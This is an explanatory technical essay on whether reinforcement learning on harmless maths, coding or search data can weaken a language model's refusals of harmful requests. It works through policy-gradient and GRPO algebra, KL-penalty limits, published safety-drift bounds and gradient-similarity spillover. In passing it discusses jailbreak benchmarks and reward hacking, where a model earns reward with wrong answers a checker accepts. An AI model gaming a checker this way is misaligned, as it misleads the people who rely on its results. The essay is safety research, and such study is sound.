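# Can reinforcement learning on harmless tasks change how a model answers harmful requests?

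## Refusals, outcome rewards and training data without harmful prompts

Developers usually train language models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for instructions to build a weapon. Many then continue training the model by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a scoring rule grades them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The tasks at this stage are usually mathematics, coding or web search, and the data may contain no requests that the model should refuse. People disagree about whether the refusals should survive this stage, and there are reasonable arguments on both sides.

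In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) applied reinforcement learning to a 405-billion-parameter model, their largest, which they had already trained to refuse. This last stage ran for 75 steps and used only the 7,500 competition problems in the MATH training set. Accuracy on the MATH test rose from 59.9 to 67.3 per cent, and the average over six safety tests rose from 85.5 to 86.7, so the model seems to have kept refusing harmful requests. However, the run was short, and a model can also raise this safety average by answering harmless requests that merely look dangerous, without refusing harmful ones more often. The two smaller models in the family, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, were trained on a broader mix of tasks and lost 1.7 and 0.7 points on the same average.

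### How a model learns to refuse

A model that has only been pretrained continues text and has no settled habit of refusing. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the open model OLMo 3 at several stages of its training on SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should refuse. The pretrained version gave harmful answers to 39.0 per cent of the requests. After one further stage of training, the chat version gave harmful answers to 3.0 per cent.

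That stage was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example responses by raising the probability it assigns to each next word in them. To teach the model to refuse, developers include harmful requests paired with refusals. In the Tülu 3 mix, 110,983 of 939,344 prompts, about 12 per cent, came from three collections on safety and non-compliance. A round of preference tuning usually follows, which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one.

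Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to refuse if the training data includes harmful prompts. In *AlphaAlign* (2025), a program detects whether a response is a refusal and compares the result with a label that marks the prompt as harmful or harmless. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) reports that training on harmful prompts alone worked poorly, with the reward quickly reaching its maximum and the responses getting shorter. Adding harmless prompts, with a separate reward for helpfulness, gave a better balance. Both setups train refusals directly, which benign-only RL (reinforcement learning with no harmful prompts in its training data) does not do.

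### Outcome rewards and the policy gradient

An outcome reward is a score for the final result of a response, such as a correct answer or a passed test. When a program checks the result, training on this reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert and colleagues extract the final answer from the response, compare it with the known solution, and award 10 points for a match and 0 otherwise. The score doesn't measure tone or whether the model should have answered at all.

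The policy gradient turns such scores into a change to the model. "Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. In one line:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, A(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\right]$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and J is the expected reward. D is the set of training prompts, and x is one of them. The current model generates the response y, which makes the training on-policy. π(y|x) is the probability that the model assigns to y after seeing x, and the gradient of its logarithm is the direction in parameter space that makes y more likely. The advantage, A(x,y), measures how much better y did than the model's usual response to x. The update makes y more likely if the advantage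 is positive and less likely if it is negative. 𝔼 is an average over the training prompts and the responses that the model samples to them, so no prompt from outside D enters it. Lambert (2026) derives the formula step by step in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

"Better than usual" needs a yardstick. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, gets one by sampling several responses to the same prompt and comparing them with each other. For a group with rewards R₁ to R_G, the advantage of response i is

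$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

where R̄ is the mean reward of the group and σ its standard deviation. Take eight attempts at one problem, of which two are right and earn 1 while six are wrong and earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then favours whatever set the two right answers apart, including features that had nothing to do with their being right.

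If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero because its numerator is zero. *F-GRPO* (2026) notes that this happens whether the answers are all wrong or all right. A lemma in *ExTra* (2026) shows that the part of the gradient that comes from the reward is then exactly zero, so only a separate penalty term, if the trainer uses one, can still change the model.

Suppose a stray harmful prompt gets into a mathematics dataset and the model refuses it all eight times. Every reward is 0, so the prompt doesn't change the model. But if the model complies once and the checker happens to give that response a point, the update pushes the model towards compliance.

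### The KL penalty, and where it applies

The usual penalty term is a KL penalty, which subtracts from the objective an amount that grows as the model moves away from a reference model, normally the version from just before reinforcement learning. KL divergence measures the distance. For a prompt x it is the average, over responses sampled from the current model, of

$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

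and a coefficient β sets its weight against the reward. Trainers have a practical reason for it: Lambert and colleagues found that runs which drifted further from the starting model typically had lower average scores across their whole test suite.

This penalty directly constrains the model's behaviour only on training prompts. Trainers compute it on the responses that the model generates during training, so x is again a training prompt. If all of those prompts are mathematics problems, the penalty measures how far the model's answers to mathematics problems have moved from the reference. A model could in principle stay close to the reference on every one of them and still change its response to a harmful prompt, and no term in the objective would reflect the change. In RLVR the penalty is also often absent. Lambert notes that many training setups for reasoning models switch it off.

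Trainers who want to keep a model's behaviour steady outside the training tasks have to add other kinds of prompts. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) combines a KL term on the model's own training responses with a separate loss that trains the model to imitate its initial version on roughly 2,500 general prompts per round. This separate loss directly keeps the model close to its initial behaviour only on the kinds of prompt the trainers included.

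### What counts as data without harmful prompts

A harmful prompt here means a request that developers want a safety-trained model to refuse. It is easy to be confident that MATH contains no such requests, but harder with most other data.

Half of the reinforcement learning prompts for the smaller Tülu 3 models, 14,973 of 29,946, were instructions that Lambert and colleagues sampled at random from a general instruction dataset and combined with a constraint that a program can check, such as a fixed number of paragraphs. A random sample may include harmful requests, and these would do more damage here than in a mathematics set. If a harmful request demands exactly three paragraphs, a one-line refusal fails the check but a compliant answer can pass, so the rewards within the group of answers favour compliance. Such requests are likely to appear in real chat logs. The same team had to produce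 a cleaned version of WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots, because some entries overlapped with their safety tests.

Some harmless requests look dangerous, like a question about how to "kill" a computer process. These borderline prompts count as benign under the definition above, yet rewarding a model for answering them works directly against its habit of refusing. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* uses such prompts to reduce needless refusals and reports that safety held up. But that training also included harmful prompts and rewarded the model for handling them safely, a counterweight that benign-only RL lacks.

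Search tools are another way harmful text can enter training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) applies GRPO to models that answer questions using a search tool. Such a model conditions each step on the question and any text the tool has returned, so the x in the formula grows during the episode. Developers can screen the questions in advance, but screening everything a search might return is much harder, and a harmless question can lead to a page with harmful instructions. How often this happens and whether it affects refusals are open questions. For now, "benign-only" is a safe description of closed problem sets but only an approximate one for chat data and search.

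### What could change, and how to measure it

"The model became less safe" can mean at least three things. The model may now answer plain harmful requests that it used to refuse. It may refuse just as often but give more capable harmful answers, because training made it better at coding or multi-step planning. Or it may still refuse plain requests but comply more often with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusals.

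The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model looks like an example of the last. Its refusal score on HarmBench, a set of mostly plain harmful requests, barely changed during the reinforcement learning stage, from 94.4 to 94.7 per cent. On "Do Anything Now", where a jailbreak template wraps the harmful request, the score fell from 69.7 to 62.0. That test has only 300 prompts, so chance gives each score an error of nearly 3 points, and the drop is only suggestive. Scores on two other jailbreak sets fell by 1.5 and 2.3 points. The earlier preference tuning had lowered the "Do Anything Now" score more, from 88.3 to 69.7. Half of the model's reinforcement learning prompts came from general instructions, so the data may have included some harmful ones.

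The standard measure is the harmful-answer rate, the share of harmful prompts that receive a harmful answer. A judge, usually another language model, decides whether each response gives real help with the harmful request. The rate depends heavily on the test setup. Latif and colleagues tested Qwen3 with its optional "thinking" mode off and on. Turning it on raised the rate of the 1.7-billion-parameter version from 31.7 to 40.8 per cent, with no change to the parameters. They also tested a version of OLMo 3 trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics directly after pretraining. Its rate was lower than that of the pretrained model on the benchmark SORRY-Bench (35.1 against 39.0 per cent) but higher on another, AILuminate (39.2 against 35.4). A comparison before and after training therefore means little unless the prompts, judge and sampling settings stay the same, and a small change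 on a single benchmark is not convincing evidence.

The choice of judge can determine whether a model appears more or less harmful after training. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses two judges. A classifier from HarmBench labels each response as harmful or not, and a second model rates its severity from 0 to 4. After reinforcement learning on mathematics, the share of one model's responses labelled harmful on a set of hate-speech instructions fell from 41.6 to 34.3 per cent, but the average severity of its responses to the same set rose from 2.14 to 2.30.

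A yes-or-no rate also fails to separate the three outcomes. If the judge marks a response as harmful only when it gives real help, a model that always complies but does so incompetently will score as fairly safe. If the model becomes more competent, its harmful rate will rise even though it refuses no less often than before. A rambling or unfinished response is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer, so one rate can't be calculated exactly from the other. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) gives separate figures for safety and refusal, whereas *Olmo 3* (2025) reports "refusal accuracy" on several benchmarks as the inverse of the attack success rate. A reasoning model may also include the harmful material in its visible reasoning but decline in its final answer. Latif and colleagues judge the two parts separately and do not count a missing answer as a refusal.

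### The two arguments

According to the no-gradient argument, RL on only harmless prompts leaves refusals intact because every term in the policy gradient comes from a harmless prompt, so no update rewards the model for answering a harmful one. If the rate of harmful answers changes anyway, the first explanations to check are harmful prompts that slipped into the data and noise in the measurement.

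The opposing argument is that the same parameters produce the responses to all prompts, so an update computed on a mathematics problem can also change the response to a request for a weapon. Such spillover to prompts outside the training data could occur through internal features that both kinds of prompt share, a change in response style, or a greater general willingness to help.

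## Why benign-only reinforcement learning might leave refusals unchanged

There are two ways to make the no-gradient argument precise. One is to follow the training updates and check whether any of them can change the model's answer to a harmful prompt. The other is to work out which policy would score best on the training objective and check whether it refuses as often as the original. Both give a clear result in a simplified setting. Cho and colleagues used the second method to derive limits on how much safety can change.

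### A policy stored as a table

Imagine a model that keeps its behaviour in a table, with one row for every possible prompt and one column for every possible response. Each cell holds a number θ(x,y), and the softmax function turns the numbers in a row into probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\theta_{x,y}}}{\sum_{y'} e^{\theta_{x,y'}}}$$

Nothing in the row for a maths problem affects the row for a request about weapons. A lemma in *Global Optimality and Finite Sample Analysis of Softmax Off-Policy Actor Critic* (2021) puts this in symbols:

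$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\partial \theta_{x',y'}} = \mathbb{1}[x = x']\,\bigl(\mathbb{1}[y = y'] - \pi_\theta(y' \mid x)\bigr)$$

Here 𝟙 equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't, so the derivative is zero whenever x and x′ are different prompts. Putting this into the policy gradient, and using the fact that the advantages on any one prompt average to zero, gives

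$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_{x,y}} = D(x)\, \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, A(x,y)$$

where D(x) is the share of the training data that prompt x makes up. For a prompt that never appears, D(x) is 0 and so is the gradient, whatever the reward function and however long the training.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) derives the same kind of expression for general decision problems, where D(x) becomes the frequency with which the policy visits a state. A rarely visited state effectively has a lower learning rate, which the paper treats as an obstacle to finding the best policy. Its proof that training eventually finds that policy therefore assumes that every state has some chance of being the starting point. The same effect helps preserve refusals, because the learning rate on a prompt absent from training is zero.

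The result holds for every batch of sampled responses, whether or not training converges. A KL penalty doesn't change it, because the penalty on a training prompt also depends only on that prompt's row. One exception is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all parameters slightly at each step. In a table, this would slowly flatten the probabilities in every row, including the rows for harmful prompts.

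The result depends on each row belonging to a whole prompt. *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Li and Zou, 2025) analyses a much smaller table, in which each row belongs to the preceding token (a word or part of a word). Two answers that contain the same token therefore share a row. If training on maths problems changes what tends to follow "Sure", the change also applies when "Sure" opens the answer to a harmful prompt.

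### The best policy under a KL penalty

The second route starts from the objective. For a single training prompt x, the trainer wants a high expected reward and a small KL penalty:

$$F(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Now take the reference model's distribution over responses and give more weight to the ones with a higher reward:

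$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Z(x) just makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging the definition expresses the reward as β log(π\*/π_ref) + β log Z(x), and substituting that into F leaves

$$F(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)$$

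The first term doesn't depend on π. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π\* is the single best policy for x. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) gives this derivation for a policy that can take any form on any prompt. The formula is much older than language models. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) points to versions in statistical physics and in control theory from the 2000s.

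Suppose every response to x earns the same reward c. Then e^(c/β) multiplies every term in the numerator and in Z(x), and it cancels:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{c/\beta}}{e^{c/\beta} \sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

If every possible response to a stray harmful prompt scores 0, the best policy for that prompt is the unchanged reference model, so the prompt does no damage.

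However, this depends heavily on the reward being constant across responses. Suppose a reference model complies with a stray harmful prompt 5 per cent of the time and otherwise refuses. If both responses get a reward of 0, the best policy still complies 5 per cent of the time. If compliance gets 1 and refusal gets 0, the best policy complies 12.5 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 99.9 per cent at β = 0.1.

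The exact formula doesn't apply to GRPO, which rescales rewards within each group of responses. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows that with rewards of 0 and 1, GRPO's best policy in each round depends on the reference model, the previous policy and that previous policy's success rate. But the constant-reward result still holds, because equal rewards make every advantage zero.

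### Token paths

Most training prompts don't have a constant reward, since training rewards some responses over others. To cover these prompts, Cho and colleagues split response writing into two steps. The model first picks a "token path" r from a finite set, then writes the response along that path. A path is roughly a way of tackling the prompt. For a harmful request, one path might be to decline at once and another to work through the request step by step.

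Each path has a success rate g(r), the chance that the response earns the reward, and a safety rate s(r), the chance that the response is safe. Both can vary by prompt. The model's overall safety on a prompt is the average of s(r), weighted by how often the model takes each path.

The theory's first assumption is that g(r) and s(r) stay fixed during training, so that training can change only how often the model takes each path. Cho and colleagues base this on earlier empirical work, including Chen and colleagues' study of arithmetic puzzles, long sums and difficult maths problems. Chen and colleagues sorted a model's solutions into patterns, such as checking each step or checking only at the end. They then gave the model the start of a solution in a given pattern and measured how often it reached the right answer. After reinforcement learning, the models used the more successful patterns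 more often. The success rate within a pattern often stayed about the same, most clearly in the arithmetic puzzles, but Chen and colleagues say only that this happens "sometimes".

This is decent evidence that g(r) can stay fixed on some maths tasks, but we can't infer much about s(r) from it because none of those experiments measured safety. Assuming s(r) is fixed also excludes the case where a model refuses as often as before but gives more capable harmful answers.

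This assumption also conflicts somewhat with the idea of a freely chosen best policy. If the trainer could adjust the probability of every response separately, the best policy would favour correct responses within each path as well as favouring paths that succeed more often. At β = 0.1, the formula for π\* would raise a path's success rate from 50 per cent to more than 99.99 per cent. Keeping g(r) fixed therefore requires assuming that training can easily change which path the model takes but not how well it carries the path out. Chen and colleagues suggest this and attribute it to the models' architecture, but it is a hypothesis about networks that doesn't follow from the mathematics.

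### The formula for safety drift

Once we accept the first assumption, the next steps are proved. Cho and colleagues apply the derivation above to paths and find that the best policy multiplies the original probability of each path by w(r) = e^(g(r)/β) and then rescales. Its average safety is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s\,w]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}$$

The covariance of s and w, which measures whether they tend to be high together, is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Substituting that in gives

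$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(s, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}$$

Cho and colleagues present this as an upper bound on the size of the change, but their proof establishes an equality, which also gives the direction. Safety improves when more successful paths tend to be safer, and worsens when they tend to be less safe.

Suppose β = 0.1 and a model takes a careful path 60 per cent of the time and a shortcut 40 per cent of the time. The careful path succeeds in 80 per cent of cases and is safe in 90 per cent, while the shortcut succeeds in 50 per cent and is safe in 70 per cent. Average safety starts at 82 per cent. The best policy takes the careful path about 97 per cent of the time, which raises average safety to 89 per cent. If we swap the two safety rates, the same policy lowers average safety from 78 to 71 per cent.

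The second assumption is that safety and success are statistically independent across paths. Since w depends only on g, the covariance is then zero, and the best policy's average safety equals the reference model's. This is the theory's main result, and the proof is correct.

The assumption that a path's success rate and safety are independent may not be realistic. If no two paths have exactly the same success rate, you can tell from the success rate which path the model took, and therefore how safe that path is. The two can then be independent only if all the paths are equally safe, in which case the model's choice of path doesn't affect safety.

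Zero correlation between safety and success is a weaker condition, but it isn't enough to keep safety unchanged. For example, if three equally likely paths have success rates of 0, 0.5 and 1, and only the middle one is safe, safety and success are uncorrelated. With a small β, however, the best policy nearly always takes the most successful path, so the chance of a safe path falls from one third to almost zero.

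The result clearly applies in two situations. On an ordinary maths problem, nearly every response is safe, so the reward has hardly any variation in safety to act on. On a harmful prompt that earns no reward whatever the response, success does not vary. Cho and colleagues mention the second case when they describe a well-designed reward as one that gives zero outside the intended task. In that case, their theorem amounts to a constant reward cancelling out.

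This argument fails when the training data includes stray harmful requests whose format a program can check, because the response that passes the check is also the unsafe one. The covariance between success and safety is then negative and possibly large.

### The worst case in numbers

For cases where independence fails, Cho and colleagues derive a bound that needs only the first assumption:

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[s]\bigr| \le \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}, \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\!\left[\left(\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{2}\right] - 1$$

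The chi-squared divergence χ² is another measure of how far apart two distributions are. The bound follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the fact that safety is never above 1. The paper describes the bound as showing that drift stays bounded even in unfavourable cases.

Suppose each path either always succeeds or always fails, and the reference model succeeds with probability p. As β goes to 0, the best policy drops every failing path and keeps the successful ones in their original proportions. Each successful path becomes 1/p times as likely as before, so

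$$\chi^2 = p \cdot \frac{1}{p^2} - 1 = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

If paths can succeed part of the time, p is instead the original probability of taking one of the paths with the highest success rate.

As β approaches 0, the bound allows safety to change by 0.33 at p = 0.9, by 1 at p = 0.5, and by 2 at p = 0.2. Safety only runs from 0 to 1, so the bound is of no use once p is 0.5 or lower, which is also where the model has most to gain from training. A β close to 0 is realistic, since Cho and colleagues set it to 0.0001 for their 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for their 32-billion-parameter model. A much stronger penalty would make the bound tighter. At β = 1 and p = 0.5, it is 0.46.

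Part of the problem is that this inequality is loose. *MMLA* (2026), a paper on systems that keep learning after deployment, uses Pinsker's inequality to bound the change in any score between 0 and 1 by the square root of half the KL divergence, which is ln(1/p) in the limit used here. The largest possible change, calculated directly, is 1 − p, and it occurs when the model's safe responses are exactly the ones that earn no reward.

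| Original success probability p | Chi-squared bound | KL bound | Largest possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 2.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The argument is stronger if we know how often the model gave harmful answers before training. The best policy makes each path at most 1/p times as likely as before, so a harmful-answer rate of u on a prompt can rise to at most u/p. A model that gives harmful answers 3 per cent of the time can reach 6 per cent at p = 0.5 and 15 per cent at p = 0.2. This is reassuring for a model that rarely complies, unless complying is the only way to earn the reward, in which case p and u are both 3 per cent and the limit is 100 per cent.

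### From separate prompts to a shared network

All of these bounds apply to individual prompts in the training set. Cho and colleagues' proof splits the objective into a separate problem for each prompt and solves each one independently. A lookup table could solve them that way, but a network that shares parameters across prompts may not be able to.

Unlike a lookup table, a real model trained on some problems gets better at others. The largest Tülu 3 model, for example, improved on maths problems outside its training set. Developers rely on this kind of spillover. Anyone making the no-gradient argument has to explain why training would change answers to new maths problems but not to harmful prompts.

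The formula for the best policy doesn't explain why refusals would stay unchanged when training includes no harmful prompts. The objective is an average over training prompts, and the derivation in *Direct Preference Optimization* holds only for those. An absent prompt contributes neither a reward nor a penalty, so it can't be treated as a prompt with a reward of zero, for which the best policy would be the reference model. Two networks could both match π\* on every maths problem and get the same score, even if one refused all harmful requests and the other refused none. A policy stored as a table would keep its original answers to absent prompts because the updates never touch those rows, but a network doesn't separate prompts in this way.

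The KL penalty doesn't close this gap, because it covers only the same training prompts. There is some experimental support for this. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) ran GRPO with the penalty (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0), and measured how much the models lost on tasks outside the training data, including two safety tests. Removing the penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. Losses were generally small in both cases, which the researchers attribute to on-policy data. However, their measure averages the safety tests with maths and other tasks, so a change in refusals alone could be hard to see.

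The theorems describe the end point of training, but real runs often stop before they get there. Agarwal and colleagues prove that plain gradient ascent on a softmax table eventually reaches the best policy, but they give no rate. If the best path is rare at the start, convergence may take extremely long even in a simple model. A run that stops early may well have changed the policy less, but the formula for π\* doesn't describe the policy at that point.

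*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) examines the same gap for reward hacking, where a model earns the reward with a wrong answer that the checker accepts. The paper finds that, at the KL-regularised optimum, RLVR acts as a "neutral filter" on the model's existing tendency to hack. But in its experiments, sharing parameters across prompts made hacking more or less common, depending largely on how much of the model's probability for the wrong answer fell on prompts where the checker accepted it. The effect disappeared when the sharing was removed. The paper doesn't test refusals, and it leaves measurements on a real language model to future work. However, it gives an example of a trained model departing from the result for separate prompts even though that result is correct.

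## How an update on one prompt changes answers to another

A network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a training update on a maths problem also changes its answers to other prompts. For a single small update, we can calculate the size of this change. It depends on how strongly training changes the answer to the maths problem, and on how much the parameters that affect that answer also affect the other one.

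### One step, two prompts

Suppose the trainer takes one step on a single response y to prompt x. The policy gradient changes the parameters by η A(x,y) ∇log π(y|x), where η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. When the inputs of a smooth function change a little, the function changes by roughly its gradient multiplied by that change. For the log-probability of a response y′ to a different prompt x′, this gives

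$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x') \;\approx\; \eta\, A(x,y)\, \bigl\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x'),\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \bigr\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for an inner product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds up the results. If it is positive, rewarding y also makes y′ more likely. In a policy stored as a table, it is zero for any two different prompts, but in a network it may not be. The inner product can also be negative, in which case the same maths training makes a harmful answer less likely. *TraPO* (2025) derives a formula of this kind for one GRPO update, but analysing the sign requires an extra assumption about how the gradients line up.

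Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, break this change into parts that are easier to interpret. They work with supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning, but the algebra carries over. Take a response of a single token. The model gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Applying the chain rule through the logits gives the change for all possible tokens at once:

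$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x') \;\approx\; \eta\, A(x,y)\; N(x')\; K(x',x)\; \bigl(e_y - \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)$$

The last bracket is the error signal on the training prompt. It subtracts the model's probabilities from e_y, a list with a 1 for the sampled token and a 0 for every other token. If the model gave the sampled token a probability of 0.99, the entry for that token is only 0.01, so a token that was already very likely produces almost no update.

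K(x′,x) is the gradient similarity of the two prompts. Let J(x) be the matrix of how strongly each parameter affects each logit on x. Then K(x′,x) = J(x′)J(x)ᵀ, known as the empirical neural tangent kernel. It has one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary, and each entry measures how much pushing one token's logit on x changes some token's logit on x′.

N(x′) is the identity matrix minus a matrix in which every row is the model's current distribution on x′. Multiplying a vector by it subtracts the same weighted average from every entry, which keeps the probabilities adding up to one.

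Ren (2025) illustrates this in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* with a network that classifies handwritten digits. After one training step on an image of a 4, the network gave the label "4" a higher probability on an image of a 9, which looks similar. Its output on an image of a 0 hardly changed. Ren and Sutherland suggest that the same process may cause some hallucinations in language models, where a model answers question A using phrases or facts it learned from the answer to question B.

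For longer responses, the context at each position is the prompt plus the tokens before it, and the total change is the sum of the contributions from every position in the training response. *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation* (2026) uses the same decomposition for GRPO, where the kernel links any two positions through their shared parameters.

This kind of spillover occurs even between answers to a single maths question. Ren applies the formula to GRPO and finds that wrong answers contain many tokens that are also necessary for right answers. Penalising wrong answers can therefore make the probability of right ones rise less, or even fall. When Ren and collaborators weakened the penalty on the tokens that the formula identified as harmful, the problem shrank and the models' maths scores improved. This is decent evidence that gradient similarity predicts real effects in reinforcement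 learning, at least between closely related responses.

### The feature part and the gradient part

*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) derives the formula for reinforcement learning directly. The change on x′ is an average over the training prompts and their sampled responses, with each response weighted by its reward. The paper then splits the gradient similarity into two parts, as *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) did for supervised fine-tuning.

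The split follows the model's architecture. Most of the network turns a context into a list of numbers, the feature vector φ(x). A final matrix W, with one row per token, turns the features into logits, so that z(x) = Wφ(x). A training step changes both W and the layers that produce φ, and each change contributes a term:

$$K(x',x) = \underbrace{\langle \phi(x'), \phi(x) \rangle\, I}_{\text{feature part}} \;+\; \underbrace{W\, \frac{\partial \phi(x')}{\partial \theta} \left(\frac{\partial \phi(x)}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} W^\top}_{\text{gradient part}}$$

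The feature part comes from the change in W. A step on x adds φ(x) times each token's entry in the error signal to that token's row of W. On another prompt x′, the token's logit therefore changes by the same entry times ⟨φ(x′), φ(x)⟩. The changes across tokens on the two prompts differ only by a scale factor.

This leads to Tomihari's second proposition, that if a response earns a positive reward and feature similarities are positive, the feature part raises the log-probability of the sampled token more than that of any other token, whatever the context. The sampled token has the largest entry in the error signal because its entry is positive or zero and all the others are negative or zero. It remains the largest after every entry is multiplied by a positive similarity and the same average is subtracted from each. For example, if "To" is rewarded at the start of a maths solution, the feature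 part also raises the log-probability of "To" the most at the start of an answer to a harmful prompt.

The update's effect may be far too small to matter. If the model opens its answer to a harmful prompt with a refusal 98 per cent of the time, it will still usually refuse after a slight rise in the log-probability of "To".

The size of the feature part depends on how similar the two prompts' features are. Tomihari measured their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, on 500 general prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The models had been through supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. The mean similarity was 0.606 for Pythia-2.8B and 0.656 for Qwen2.5-3B, which is high because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a similarity close to 0. The lowest values were 0.247 for Pythia and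 0.042 for Qwen, so the assumption of positive similarity held in both samples. Qwen's similarities varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.324 against Pythia's 0.085, so its mean is a poor predictor of the similarity between any particular pair of prompts.

Tomihari compared general prompts with each other and did not separate harmful ones, so 0.6 is not the similarity between a maths problem and a request for a weapon. It also covers only the feature part. Tomihari argues that the feature part is too uniform for a model to learn much about individual prompts from it, and that effective learning has to rely on the gradient part, which can link some pairs of prompts strongly and others weakly or negatively. The gradient part is probably more important for refusals, and feature similarities don't measure it.

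### From one step to a whole run

The formula drops terms of order η², so it is accurate for one small step. Tomihari considers the missing terms negligible because trainers use low learning rates and usually cap the size of the gradient, but Ren says they can matter over a long training run. The derivation also assumes plain gradient steps. Most trainers use the Adam optimiser, which rescales the gradient of each parameter separately, so the inner product should be weighted.

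Another worry is that K changes as the network learns. Ren found that the size of the similarities changed a lot while the digit classifier was training, but the ranking of which digits influenced which stayed fairly stable. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) similarly reports that the kernel changes while language models are being fine-tuned, but its directional structure stays constant.

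*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also provides some direct evidence from RLVR. The team tracked the log-probability of each token in a fixed set of reasoning traces through training. For most tokens, the path was close to a straight line, with an R² (the share of the variation that the line accounts for) above 0.7. For instance, "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely. The pattern held across 13 settings, with models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The team also proves that if the model stays near its starting point, the GRPO gradient stays close to one fixed direction, the average gradient of successful responses at the start of training.

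If that holds for refusals, a developer could, with little compute, take the inner product of this direction with the gradient of a harmful answer before training and predict whether the answer will become more or less likely. But the traces in the study were reasoning problems, and a path can be straight without having the slope that the formula gives at the first step. So the one-step formula is a reasonable guide to the direction of spillover over a run, but a much weaker guide to its size.

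### A worked example with two prompts

Imagine a model that makes a single decision, whether to answer or refuse, from a score s(x) = w·φ(x). The features φ have length 1 and stay fixed, and only w changes. The probability of answering is

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s(x)}}$$

Training the model to answer one benign prompt adds some multiple of φ(benign) to w at every step, so the total change after any number of steps is c·φ(benign) for some number c. The benign prompt's score rises by c, because its features have length 1, and a harmful prompt's score rises by c times the similarity of the two prompts. This is exact for a whole run because the features are fixed.

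Suppose training raises the chance that the model answers the benign prompt from 90 to 99 per cent. The odds rise from 9:1 to 99:1, a factor of 11, so c = ln 11 ≈ 2.40. A harmful prompt that the model answers 2 per cent of the time starts with a score of −3.89. At a similarity of 0.6, its score rises by 1.44 to −2.45, and the model answers it about 7.9 per cent of the time. At a similarity of 0.1, the score rises by only 0.24, and the rate rises to about 2.5 per cent.

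| Similarity to the benign prompt | Harmful prompt answered 2% of the time at first | Harmful prompt answered 30% of the time at first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 2.5% | 35% |
| 0.6 | 7.9% | 64% |

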